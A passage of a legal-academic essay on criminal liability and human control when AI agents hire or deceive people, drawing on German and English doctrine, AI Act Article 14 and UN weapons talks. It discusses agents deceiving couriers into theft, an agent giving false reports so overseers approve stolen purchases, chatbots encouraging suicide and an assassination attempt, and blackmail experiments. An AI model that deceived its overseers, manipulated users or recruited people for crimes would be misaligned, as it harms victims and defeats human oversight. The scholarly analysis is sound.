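An AI agent can pay a person to do physical work it cannot do itself, such as carrying a box of valves out of a yard. Krook (2026) argues in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that agents can already commit physical crimes this way, without advanced robots. A user gives the agent a payment card and an account on a freelance platform, and the agent writes the job description, exchanges messages with the worker and pays.

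The platform RentAHuman lets AI agents hire people for tasks. Listed tasks have included taking a photograph, attending a meeting, tasting food, and surveying the quality of a high school in Haiti. One agent posted a request for someone to bring its user a cold Pepsi at the door of a club in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 on 13 February 2026. The site is opaque and some users call it a scam, so it is better evidence that such a service is possible than that many people work for AI agents.

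Krook is mainly worried that an agent could divide a criminal plan into individually legal errands and give each one to a different worker. None of the workers would know what the errands were for.

Suppose the purchasing agent cannot find 40 valves in time. It hires a courier to collect valves from a certain yard and tells him that the company has bought them, although its records show that the owner refused to sell. The courier takes someone else's property, believing it belongs to the company. He is in the same position as the nurse. If tests confirm that the agent adapts its story to what he believes, the agent meets all three conditions.

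The agent also pays another man to rent the van. He knows no more than the courier, but renting a van is not theft. The agent may control the rental through the renter's mistake, but the renter is not the person in front for the theft. Most of the errands that worry Krook are like the van rental, whereas the criteria for indirect perpetration fit only the worker whose errand completes the offence.

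English lawyers would call the courier an innocent agent. Krook quotes Glanville Williams, who says the law treats such a person "as a puppet". Krook illustrates the doctrine with *Saunders and Archer*, a sixteenth-century case in which a husband gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and gave the rest to their child, who died. She was not guilty of murder because she did not know about the poison, but the court convicted her husband of murdering the child.

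The wife in this case was clearly innocent, but it is less clear that the husband controlled what happened. He knew what the apple would do to anyone who ate it, but he meant it for his wife, and nobody had planned for the child to have it. He used her ignorance to bring about the child's death only if he saw her pass the apple on and kept quiet. An AI agent's plan can also take a turn that, according to its records, the agent did not foresee, and the agent would then not have controlled that part of the outcome.

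A courier who takes an item knowing that its owner refused to sell it is a thief, regardless of who hired him. Krook thinks wilful ignorance, where a worker suspects something but chooses not to ask, may also be enough for guilt in English law.

### Krook's scenarios

Krook sets out three scenarios. In one, a user with a lawful aim tells an agent to "make me lots of money", and it organizes a pyramid scheme, hiring people to set up the company and arrange the meetings. The user is shocked to find out. In another, the user is anonymous, so nobody can establish what they wanted. In the last, agents pass tasks to other agents, which hire the workers. Krook later adds a scenario in which a user tricks the agent into helping with a crime, and one in which a group of users give it instructions together.

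The German criteria give different results for these cases. In the pyramid scheme, there may have been no human who steered anything criminal. Where the user is anonymous, somebody may well have had control, acting through the worker with the agent as a tool, even though the police cannot find that person.

Information can get lost when agents instruct other agents. The agent that hires the courier may have received only an order to have the valves collected, in which case it, like the courier, would have no information about the owner's refusal. An evaluator would have to trace the messages back to an agent whose records contained the refusal. If the refusal did not influence the order, no one exploited the courier's mistake.

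To show the size of the problem, Krook assesses the liability of four parties (user, agent, developer and worker) in each of the five scenarios. Of the 20 combinations, he finds the party clearly liable in one and not liable in nine. In the other ten, liability depends on knowledge, intent or negligence. Counting all nine as gaps would overstate the problem. Five of them concern the agent itself, which Krook does not think the law should punish anyway, and a scenario leaves a gap only if no party is liable.

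### Users led to harm themselves

Deception matters differently in law when the deceived person harms only themselves. Suicide is not an offence in Germany, so nobody can be punished for instigating it. Erkens (2009) points out in *Über Wesen und Grenze mittelbarer Täterschaft* that somebody who tricks another person into suicide is therefore either guilty of killing them or not guilty of any part in the death. This makes it tempting for courts to find that the deceiver controlled the act.

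The woman in the Sirius case was mistaken about what she was doing. Reuß (2017), in *Sirius, Katzenkönig und Co*, recounts how the man posed as a doctor of psychology and advised her on every question in life, often in telephone calls lasting hours. He took 30,000 marks from her for the meditations of a monk he had invented. Later he told her that the body of an artist was waiting for her in a hotel on Lake Geneva, and had her take out life insurance with him as the beneficiary. Koch stresses that she expected to go on living on earth.

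Erkens contrasts this with a case that the BGH decided in December 1985. A wife wanted to be rid of her depressed husband, who knew about her affair but could not leave her. She proposed that they die together, although she did not intend to die. He drank the poison she had prepared, but she did not. Unlike the woman in the Sirius case, he knew that he would die, and he was wrong only about whether his wife would die with him.

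The trial court thought this deception made her a murderer acting through her husband. The BGH upheld the conviction but left open whether a mistake about the reason for acting is enough. It relied on the fact that she chose a moment that evening when he was dejected, pressed him to act at once so that he could not think it over, carried out her plan within a few hours, and determined all the essential details.

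Erkens thinks she had no control. He argues that if mistaken reasons counted, nobody could say whether a lie about the relegation of somebody's favourite football club, the world economy or an unfaithful spouse turns a person into a tool. He would draw the line where the law excuses people who harm others, for example because of a mental disorder or a threat to life. Most of the writers he surveys disagree. They ask whether the person's decision would count as valid consent, which a deception about the reason can rule out.

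The BGH's newer decisions are closer to that majority. In the October 2023 case, the man had cut his partner off from relatives, insulted him daily and attacked him physically. The partner was 77, severely depressed and emotionally dependent on him. The man telephoned him from a flat 60 kilometres away and pressured him for more than eight hours, until the partner saw no other way out. The BGH held that a person decides freely only if they know everything relevant to the decision and can weigh it up. But it added that an unfree decision is not enough to establish control. The person behind it must also hold the events in his hands, which courts have to judge from all the circumstances.

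In August 2025 the BGH (2025) upheld the conviction of a retired doctor who had helped a 37-year-old woman kill herself. During an episode of depression she had changed her mind repeatedly, sometimes within hours, and she was afraid that another attempt would fail. The doctor falsely promised to ensure her death if necessary, which contributed to her decision. She knew that she would die, so on Koch's and Erkens's approach the lie alone would not have given him control. The judges treated the lie as one of several defects in her decision, alongside her illness and her wavering.

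The man in the 2023 case used only words that night, from a distance, so a chatbot could in principle do the same. Krook (2025) argues in *Manipulation and the AI Act* that chatbots with human names and personalities win the trust of lonely or ill users, and detect and mirror their moods. Over weeks or months, this can deepen a user's despair. He refers to a Belgian man whom a chatbot encouraged to kill himself and meet it in heaven.

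Someone who expects to meet a chatbot in heaven knows that he has to die first, unlike the woman in the Sirius case. Erkens would treat hopes about an afterlife as only a reason for the act. Under the BGH's recent decisions, the promise of such a meeting could help make a decision unfree, particularly if the person was ill, but steering would still be necessary.

A chatbot that mirrors its user, agreeing with whatever they propose, will encourage a suicidal user to die and, on a better day, encourage the same user to look for treatment. It reinforces the user's current inclination but does not direct the conversation towards a result. An evaluator could test for this by simulating a user who changes their mind, as the doctor's patient did. A chatbot that returns to suicide after the user has given it up comes much closer to steering than one that drops the subject. A chatbot that only mirrors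 can be just as dangerous as one that steers, and its sellers may have a duty to change it, even though no person or machine controlled the death.

### Encouragement without deception

In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of a royal residence in England with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had talked at length with Sarai, a companion he had created in the chatbot app Replika. According to Krook, when he told it he was an assassin, it answered "I'm impressed." It called his purpose "very wise" and assured him he would succeed. In 2023 the sentencing judge found that these words were part of the reason he acted.

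Krook thinks a human who said the same things would probably have been guilty of encouraging the crime. English law requires little for this. In one case the Court of Appeal held that it would be enough for a man who is told that somebody intends to kill his wife to reply "oh goody".

The chatbot encouraged Chail but did not control the act. Like the husband in Hefendehl's example who beats up his wife's supposed lover, Chail understood the act and decided on it himself. He knew whom he wanted to kill and brought the plan to the chatbot, which had no information about it that he lacked. A human who encouraged him in the same way would have been a helper.

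A promise from the chatbot and Chail's mental illness complicate the case. Krook reports in the earlier paper that the chatbot told Chail they would be "together forever" afterwards. This resembles an example from Erkens, in which someone persuades a man to kill a political opponent by promising him paradise. The persuader is only an instigator, because the man understands the killing. Even if Chail's illness ruled out guilt, whoever encouraged him would not automatically have control, by the reasoning of the BGH's decision on the nephew. The chatbot would also have had to steer him, and it mostly agreed with him.

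### What tests of chatbots measure

Some recent tests concern users who, like Chail, know what they are doing. In 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and CNN posed as people planning violent attacks and asked ten chatbots about targets and weapons. Krook reports that eight of the ten helped in more than half of their responses. These results are evidence that chatbots would assist a crime, but not that they would deceive anyone into committing one.

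In a 2025 test by Reuters, the chatbot Grok wrote a fraudulent email aimed at elderly people when asked to. An older person deceived by such an email would be an instrument of the person who requested it, not of Grok.

Anthropic's 2025 blackmail experiments come closer to a machine steering a human on its own initiative. Krook takes them as evidence that an agent could recruit people for a crime. But the experiments measured how often models made threats, such as threatening to expose a fictional executive's affair, not how often people give in to them. On the majority view in Germany, an executive who gave in would still be responsible, because § 35 does not cover threats to reputation.

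Telling people that they are talking to a machine may not protect them. In a 2020 study by Shi and colleagues, which Krook cites, some users took a chatbot for a human even though it had been identified as a chatbot. That study concerned much older software. Krook also points to growing evidence that such labels can increase trust in a system. The label would not have helped the courier, because he could know that a machine had hired him and still believe that the company owned the valves.

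An experiment to measure control would have to include the human's decision. An evaluator could ask two groups of overseers to approve or reject the same purchases, some of them of stolen goods, with all payments blocked. One group would receive accurate reports from the agent and the other false ones. If the first group approved 5% of the purchases of stolen goods and the second approved 90%, the false reports would account for most of the second group's approvals. If both groups approved 90%, the overseers probably were not reading the reports, and the false ones would have made no difference.

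### Why approval on a false report is no evidence of control

Suppose the purchasing agent needs the overseer's approval for a payment of €9,200. It reports that the seller has proved ownership of the valves, although its records show that the seller refused to. The overseer approves the payment. The company's log now contains her name, the time and the word "approved", and the company may present this entry as proof that a human controlled the purchase.

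The log proves only that she took the last step, as the nurse did. She would have approved the purchase whether or not the goods were stolen, because the report would have read the same. Her approval is therefore not evidence that she controlled whether the company bought stolen goods.

The difference shows up in the numbers. Suppose three in every 1,000 proposed purchases are of stolen goods, and the overseer sees only reports that never mention it. If she approves everything, three in every 1,000 approved purchases are of stolen goods, or 0.3%, the same share as before she looked. Now suppose she has independent access to the documents, detects four-fifths of the stolen goods and never rejects an honest seller. On average she approves 997 honest purchases and 0.6 stolen ones, so the share falls to

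0.6 / 997.6 ≈ 0.06%.

Her approval is now informative because it partly depends on the goods. The company's log would look almost the same in both situations.

The company may object that she could have asked for the documents. If we treat her like Koch's judges, who have to investigate for themselves, the agent did not control the purchase of stolen goods. But it does not follow that she did, because she still did not know the goods were stolen. Nobody may have controlled that aspect of the purchase.

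As in the example of the 400 approvals, she did control whether €9,200 left the account, if the amount in the report was correct.

The source of the falsehood also matters. If the seller sends forged proof of ownership and the agent passes it on, the agent has no better information than the overseer. The seller is then the person behind, and he deceives her partly through the agent. If the agent's records contradict its report, an investigator should find out whether somebody instructed or trained it to lie. The AI alone is behind her only if nobody did.

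### When the one behind cannot answer

In the syringe case, a court can acquit the nurse of intentional killing and still convict the doctor of it. Krook describes responsibility as moving upwards, from the person who acts to the one who coordinates. If the coordinator is an AI, there is no person to whom responsibility can move. The courier who collected the valves did not commit theft under German law, because theft requires intent, and no court can convict the agent.

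The philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. He argued that manufacturers normally answer for defects in their products but cannot foresee how a learning machine will behave, so society must either do without such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do. The courier's case adds a human who carried out the act himself and has a good excuse.

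One response is to punish users and workers only if they know about the crime or recklessly ignore the risk. This covers a user who deliberately has an agent deceive couriers. The main objection is that it leaves the gap open, because a user with a lawful aim and a deceived worker are both innocent by this standard. Krook expects the gap to narrow as the risks become common knowledge. Users could then more easily foresee what their agents might do, and workers might have to make enquiries before accepting a very large transfer of money, though a man asked to rent a van has no reason to do so.

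Krook also proposes strict liability, which does not require fault, for users and workers where a risk is common knowledge. He models users' liability on the Animals Act 1971, which makes the keeper of a dangerous animal liable for the harm it does. Someone who released an agent known to commit crimes, or one without safeguards, would be liable in the same way.

This proposal has a serious flaw for workers, because strict liability would remove the protection that the innocent-agent doctrine gives people who did not know what they were doing. A court could convict the courier because everybody knows that AI agents sometimes lie, even though he had no way to detect this lie. The objection is weaker for users, who choose the AI agent and benefit from its work. But Krook concedes that a test based on known dangers would probably reintroduce foreseeability, because an AI agent may do harm in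 a way that it never has before.

His proposed offence of knowingly bypassing an AI's safeguards avoids this problem because it requires intent. It would need an exception for researchers who bypass safeguards to find their weaknesses. It also would not cover the courier's case, since nobody had bypassed any safeguards.

Developers are better placed than users or workers to make a model less likely to deceive people. Krook would hold developers strictly liable for harms to society as a whole, as the law does with chemical manufacturers whose waste endangers public health. He would also adopt an Australian approach that infers a company's state of mind from its systems and policies. A company that released an agent without serious testing could then count as reckless even if none of its directors intended or foresaw a crime.

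The main objection is that developers would be punished for harm they could not have prevented. Krook himself notes that people still find ways round safeguards after many years of research. The collection edited by Gless and Whalen-Bridge (2024), *Human–Robot Interactions and Substantive Law*, begins by warning that standards of care should not be so strict that they hold back useful technology. It recommends strict licensing of self-learning robots and compensation without proof of individual negligence, rather than punishing people merely for developing them. In the same collection, Thomas Weigend would punish companies for what their robots do only if humans acting for the company were at least negligent in designing, programming or controlling them. This ties punishment to fault, but means that nobody is criminally responsible for the harm if everybody was careful.

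In another chapter, Marta Bo concludes that criminal law criteria for attributing harm can be used to test whether the programmers of autonomous weapons and self-driving cars had meaningful human control. This comes close to using the German doctrine as a test for AI agents, though she too starts by asking who is liable.

Krook describes proposals by some scholars to hold the AI itself responsible, either by giving agents legal duties or by creating a separate system of penalties to deter them. He considers punishment unworkable. A user can get around a ban on one instance of a model by opening a new chat, and a ban on the whole model also punishes countless instances that did nothing wrong. Krook adds that agents have no bodies to imprison and feel no guilt. The objection about multiple instances is more convincing, because it would remain even if an agent could suffer.

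A recent proposal would group all of a user's agents into an "A-corp", a kind of company that could make contracts, spend money and pay fines. Krook thinks this would make it easier to hold somebody accountable but would still leave gaps. The A-corp seems better suited to compensating victims than to punishing an AI, since the money would presumably come from the user.

The owner of the valves may mainly want compensation. According to the opening chapter in Gless and Whalen-Bridge, the ordinary law of damages and compulsory insurance could provide it, perhaps together with a legal status that allowed robots to own assets. If neither the company nor the developer could have foreseen that the agent would lie to a courier, the owner would get the money and no court would convict anyone, which seems fairer than convicting the courier.

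## The doctrine's criteria compared with other definitions of human control

Under the German criteria, no human controlled the theft that the deceived courier carried out. Other definitions can lead to different results, partly because they were written for other purposes. Philosophers wanted to know when people are still morally responsible for what a machine does, while EU lawmakers wanted companies to build systems that people can supervise.

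### Tracking and tracing

The most detailed philosophical definition builds on a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In their view, people are responsible for an action if they have "guidance control" over it. The process that led to the action must respond to reasons, so that a strong reason against the action would usually have stopped them. Someone with severe agoraphobia who cannot go into the street to help an injured person fails this condition. The process must also be their own, which it is not if somebody has brainwashed them.

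Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, extend this theory to machines by treating them as part of the process through which people act. They set two conditions for meaningful human control:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system is able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and also that others may legitimately hold them to account for it.

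Tracking depends on what the system would have done if the facts or the reasons had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software trained to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. Most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, and the software learned to recognize the snow. Its answers were usually right, but it would have mistaken a husky in the snow for a wolf.

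Tracing can fail even if people have all the necessary knowledge between them. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but think only the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept this responsibility but overestimate the weapon's abilities. No single person understands both the weapon and their own responsibility for it, so it is not under meaningful human control.

An evaluator who repeats a purchase and changes one fact at a time, as the German criteria suggest, is also testing for tracking. But tracing and the German criteria require different knowledge. For tracing, it is enough that somebody is in a position to understand the system's abilities and possible effects. The German criteria require the overseer to know the decisive facts of the particular purchase. An overseer who has studied how the purchasing agent tends to fail, but has not opened the delivery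 note, can satisfy tracing without knowing what she is paying for.

The definitions also differ on whose control matters. Under tracking, the relevant reasons may belong to designers or lawmakers instead of the user. A self-driving car, for instance, should follow the traffic rules even if its driver interprets them differently. An evaluator can therefore find that a system is under human control without naming one person who controlled what it did.

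The difficult word in this definition is "relevant". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people with different values may disagree about whether a system meets the tracking condition. The German criteria have a similar weakness, but a company can deal with it by listing the decisive facts in advance.

### Three roles instead of one rule

Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, derive their definition from moral and legal duties in war. They give humans three roles:

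- **Fail-safe actor:** a human prevents a malfunctioning weapon from attacking civilians or causing excessive damage.
- **Accountability attractor:** humans keep enough control for a court to convict somebody justly if the weapon breaks the law.
- **Moral agency enactor:** a human, not a machine, makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property.

In the first role, human supervision can be useful even if the machine is more accurate on average, because a person would easily notice some of the machine's errors. In tests, for example, researchers have led image-recognition systems to mistake school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles.

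Amoroso and Tamburrini reject any single rule for all weapons. The Dutch government holds that commanders exercise enough control when they plan an attack. This may work for a fixed target they have already located. It does not work well for Israel's Harpy NG, which can circle over an area for up to nine hours looking for enemy radar, because the enemy may move the radar next to a school in that time. A ban on all autonomy would go too far, since it would also cover widely accepted defences against incoming missiles. Amoroso and Tamburrini would require a high level of human control by default and allow exceptions only for particular weapons and uses that states agree on.

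Johannes Himmelreich's definition of control comes close to the German idea of deciding whether an act happens. In his account, a commander controls whether an outcome occurs if there is an order she can give such that the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations if she gave it, and would not occur if she didn't.

This definition is clear but too broad on its own. If we replace the order with an action, the colleague who unknowingly passes on the poisoned syringe controls the patient's death, because the patient dies if he passes it on and lives if he does not. Amoroso and Tamburrini partly solve this problem by requiring the commander to be confident that the real situation resembles the one she has in mind. Even with this requirement, a manager whose well-informed staff always obey would have control, which the responsibility principle normally excludes.

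The three roles only partly overlap with the German criteria. A fail-safe actor needs the power to stop or correct the machine, and the knowledge to use it. The accountability role, however, makes a just conviction part of the definition of control, which again risks circular reasoning. The moral role has no counterpart in the German doctrine, which concerns who made a decision, not whether a human should have made it.

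### Commanders and employers

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a military or civilian superior can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish crimes only if they had effective control over the subordinates who committed them. In the case of the Congolese militia leader Jean-Pierre Bemba, the International Criminal Court's trial judges defined effective control as the "material ability" to prevent or repress the crimes or to submit the matter to the competent authorities. The appeals judges later overturned his conviction. Signs of effective control include the power to give orders and have them followed, to discipline and remove fighters, and to send them into battle or withdraw them.

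Some scholars think that people can have this kind of control over autonomous weapons, because they can replace or withdraw them and limit them to a certain area, target or period. Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, objects that armed forces make such decisions about every weapon they own, and nobody calls the other weapons subordinates. When commanders train soldiers, they can rely on the soldiers' common sense and basic morality, and can threaten them with punishment. Commanders also have a duty to punish soldiers' crimes or report them to the authorities. Effective control means being able to fulfil such duties, and no commander can fulfil this one towards a machine, so Spadaro concludes that control over a weapon is different in kind.

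Her argument is convincing as an account of the existing law but weaker as an objection to comparing the two kinds of control for other purposes. A company cannot punish its purchasing agent, but it can retrain or replace it. Retraining does not express blame, but it can change what the agent does next, which is the part of punishment that matters for control. Spadaro's point about other weapons matters more for a definition, because if being able to withdraw something were enough for control, we would control everything we can switch off.

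Command responsibility also separates power from knowledge. Effective control concerns only power, and knowledge is a further requirement. For military commanders at the International Criminal Court, it is enough that they should have known about the crimes. A commander who never reads a report can therefore have effective control and be liable. By the German criteria, he would have no control over the crimes he did not know about.

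The doctrine still applies to the people around a weapon. If an operator commits a war crime with it, the operator's superior can be liable for not preventing the crime. Some weapons are hard even for operators to direct. Spadaro cites research on swarms, groups of machines that respond to each other as they pursue a common goal. A swarm's operators cannot steer it as a whole and can only change how the machines react to each other and to their surroundings. An overseer of 200 purchasing agents has a similar problem if the agents copy each other's work.

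American agency law, which governs how one person acts on behalf of another, provides another definition of control. Employers normally have to pay for harm that their employees cause at work, but not for harm caused by independent contractors. The main test of whether a worker is an employee is whether the employer controls, or has the right to control, the manner and means of the work. A family that hires a painter for a fixed price chooses the color of the wall, while a company with a painter on its staff can also tell him which brush to use and where to start. Spadaro mentions that US law can hold corporations criminally liable on a related basis, for acts their agents commit within the scope of their authority and for the corporation's benefit.

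This test helps separate results from methods. An overseer who asks for 40 valves at no more than €9,500 resembles the family, since she specifies the result and leaves the bargaining to the agent. But the company also has the right to tell the agent how to bargain, and under agency law that right counts even if nobody uses it. This rule makes sense for deciding who pays, because employers should not escape liability by ignoring what their staff do. As a definition of control over an act, however, it would treat a company as having control even if the company had never considered how its agent treats suppliers.

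### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The oversight should prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The article covers the abilities that Trincado Castán discusses, such as interpreting an output correctly and stopping the system. For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, it also requires in most cases that two people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires organizations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

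These duties apply only to high-risk systems. The Act lists high-risk uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement, and also covers AI safety components in certain regulated products. It excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes. Buying valves is not on the list, so Article 14 would probably not apply to the purchasing agent.

The original starting date for the listed uses was 2 August 2026. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

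Article 14 concerns what an overseer can do, and a provider has to meet it before selling the system, whereas the German criteria concern what a person knew and decided in a particular case. A system could therefore comply with Article 14 even if its overseer had no control over one of its purchases.

### The wording in the UN talks

States have discussed human control over autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that works by consensus. In 2019 they endorsed the principle, which Amoroso and Tamburrini quote, that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use lethal force. That principle doesn't mention control, but drafts from 2025 went further and called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

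In early September 2026, an expert group completed the report on its sessions since 2024, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that nearly 130 countries agreed on the text, which defines lethal autonomous weapons.

The main changes concerned the safeguards. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) summarizes a Washington Post investigation, which reported that the United States and Russia forced the removal of a requirement that humans review targets selected by AI. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, adds that diplomats from the two countries deleted the words "predictable and reliable" in the last 15 hours of the talks. The Washington Post relied on anonymous sources. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots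 ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) criticizes the report for not fully reflecting the progress states had made, but considers it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

The deleted passages correspond to two things a person needs for control under the German criteria. Reviewing a target can show a person what the weapon is about to hit, and a predictable weapon lets them determine the outcome beforehand. A text without either requirement could still mention human control, but it would be hard to say what the human has to know or be able to do.

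The treaty's members met again in November to decide whether to start negotiations. Halfway through the conference, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened on the last night. At around two in the morning, the text still provided for states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three they had been removed. The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its content or whether it would be binding.

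Løvold, whose newsletter favours a treaty, concludes that the consensus rule gives Russia and the United States a veto over binding rules. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to their opposition. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report, the expert group will continue drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the document should be legally binding. Companies and armies will therefore not get a binding definition of human control from these talks before then.

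### From human control to criminal liability

In *La atribución de responsabilidad penal por los hechos cometidos por sistemas autónomos*, the Spanish criminal lawyer Romeo Casabona (2022) uses human control as a basis for criminal liability. The proposal does the reverse and uses criminal law to define human control.

Like Teichmann, he rejects indirect perpetration through an AI system. There is no other person between the user and the victim, and he does not think a machine could act by mistake or under coercion, or take the place of a child or a member of a criminal hierarchy. Someone who uses an AI system to commit an offence is therefore a direct perpetrator.

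For harm done by more autonomous systems, he would hold people such as designers, manufacturers, distributors or users liable if they had a sphere of control over the system and intentionally or negligently failed in the duties that came with it. He suggests that lawmakers could treat these offences as breaches of special duties and add a general clause, as they do for crimes of omission. His proposal resembles Bo's account of human control as a set of duties.

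Humans would review and validate the decisions that a system proposes or carries out. An accredited independent body would also examine certain systems before they went on sale. If a system was involved in an offence, the court could order it reprogrammed or destroyed. Romeo Casabona would extend such measures to every copy of the same model if necessary, because they all carry the same risk. This broader approach would suit a fleet of purchasing agents, where replacing only the copy that bought the stolen valves would achieve little.

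He concedes that "meaningful human control", particularly the word "meaningful", is still too imprecise for criminal law, because people must be able to tell from a statute what it prohibits. He leaves closer study of the concept for later. The German criteria could supply some of the missing detail, such as whether the user knew the decisive facts and could still stop the system. But lawmakers could use only the factual criteria, since defining control by a person's duties would make the reasoning circular. They would also have to set the thresholds themselves, because a criminal statute cannot leave each company to choose its own.

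### The purchasing agent under three definitions

The table applies three of these definitions to the purchasing agent. The verdicts are inferences, since none of the sources discusses this agent. For the doctrine and for tracking and tracing, "yes" means that a human controlled the feature. For Article 14, which is assumed to apply, "yes" means that the overseer could effectively supervise the feature.

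| Variant of the purchasing agent | The doctrine's criteria | Tracking and tracing | Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It pays the sum and the account she entered | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| She cannot stop it, and it invents a rival offer | No | No | No |
| Payments to payees it chose clear in two seconds | No | Yes, if it reliably follows the company's reasons | No |
| Its developer secretly trained it to favour a relative's firm | Yes, the developer | Depends on whose reasons count | No |
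| She approves 400 payments in a shift from summaries | The amount, but not whether the goods are stolen | Depends on the agent, not on her | Doubtful |
| Invented offers spread through a fleet of copies | No | No | No |
| An unannounced update changes how it ranks suppliers | The payment, but not the ranking | Depends on whose reasons count | Probably yes |
| Everyone is careful, but good forgeries hide a theft | No | Yes, if it usually detects stolen goods | Yes |
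| She exploits its failure to notice missing digits | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| She accepts that three in 1,000 purchases will be of stolen goods | The rate, but not a single purchase | Yes | Probably yes |
| It conceals from her that the seller proved nothing | No | No | No |
| It deceives a courier into taking someone else's valves | No | No | No |

The two-second payments could satisfy tracking and tracing even if nobody can step in, provided that the agent reliably chooses payees as the company would want and somebody understands how it does so. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say explicitly that a person can be in control without being close to the act in space or time. By the German criteria, however, the overseer does not control a choice of payee that she neither made beforehand nor could correct.

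In the case of the developer who favours a relative's firm, the result under tracking depends on whose reasons count as "relevant". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow designers' reasons to count, and they accept that a system can be under human control while it pursues a bad goal. In their example, a commander deliberately uses a weapon that cannot comply with the law of war, and the weapon is under control because it serves her purposes. The developer seems to be in the same position. But if only the company's reasons are relevant to its purchases, tracking fails, although a human determined the result. Under the German criteria, the developer is the person in control. Under Article 14, the arrangement fails because the overseer cannot detect the preference.

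The unannounced update raises the same difficulty. Tracing is possible because the developer knows about the new ranking, but whether the agent tracks the relevant reasons depends on whether these include the company's preference for low prices. The overseer can read and reject the result, which is probably enough for Article 14, although an authority might object that she did not know what the system now does.

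For the 400 approvals, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would give little weight to the overseer's clicks, since they regard a human's presence in the process as neither sufficient nor necessary for control. If the agent reliably recognized stolen goods and someone else understood how it did so, the purchases could be under human control even if the overseer read very little. Article 14 is harder to apply because she can reject any payment, but the article requires effective oversight, and 72 seconds with a summary is hardly enough for that.

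The careful purchase of stolen valves shows most clearly how judging a system differs from judging an act. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to respond to the relevant reasons on a sufficient number of occasions, so one good forgery does not put it outside human control. Article 14 does not require perfect results either. Under the German criteria, nobody controlled the purchase, because nobody knew the valves were stolen. These verdicts are compatible, because a well-controlled system can sometimes do things nobody decided on. The same applies to the three purchases of stolen goods in every 1,000, where the overseer controls only the rate.

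### Comparing what the human and the machine know

Unlike the doctrine, the other definitions don't compare the human's information about an act with the machine's. Tracing requires somebody to understand the system, and Article 14 requires the overseer to be able to interpret its output. People can meet both requirements even if the overseer never sees a warning in the agent's records about a supplier's bank account. An auditor can find this problem only by comparing the records with the overseer's screen. The comparison takes little technical knowledge, and the auditor can make it separately for each payment.

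The comparison also works when the agent has the advantage. If the overseer knows that the papers are false and the agent does not, she may be steering the agent. If the agent's records contain the truth and it tells her something else, it may be steering her. Tracking and tracing concern only human control, so neither an agent that deceives the overseer nor one that regularly misses forgeries would count as under human control. But the company could address missed forgeries by giving the agent better access to official registers, while deception would require it to stop relying on the agent's own reports.

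Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account could probably accommodate this difference. In their view, a person who acts under manipulation may respond to somebody's reasons, but not to their own. They use this case as a comparison for machines that no human properly understands. It would apply at least as well to an overseer who approves a payment because an agent lied, but the account would need a test for when a machine is the manipulator.

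### Degrees, design and reasons

German criminal law divides people into perpetrators, instigators and helpers, and has no scale for how much control each of them has. An overseer's control is often a matter of degree. If three in every 1,000 proposed purchases are of stolen goods, an overseer who detects 90% of them lets through 0.3 on average, and one who detects 60% lets through 1.2. Neither overseer controls the purchases she misses. The doctrine does not specify what detection rate a company should accept.

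The other definitions are more flexible about how much control they require. Under Article 14, the oversight measures depend on the risk, and Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow less control over weapons that only shoot down missiles. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expect a care robot to respond more to a user's distress than a shop robot does. None gives a number either, but each at least gives a reason to require more control in some settings than in others.

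The doctrine also offers little help with design, because courts use it to judge acts that have already happened. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn their two conditions into advice for engineers and institutions. If a self-driving car cannot deal safely with cyclists, a city can keep it under control by giving it a separate lane. If the car sometimes needs its driver to take over, somebody has to find out whether drivers are able and motivated to do so, and perhaps change their training and licences. A company could likewise let the agent buy only from suppliers that a person has checked. The German criteria explain why this limit gives the person more control, but the idea of changing the agent's surroundings does not come from the doctrine.

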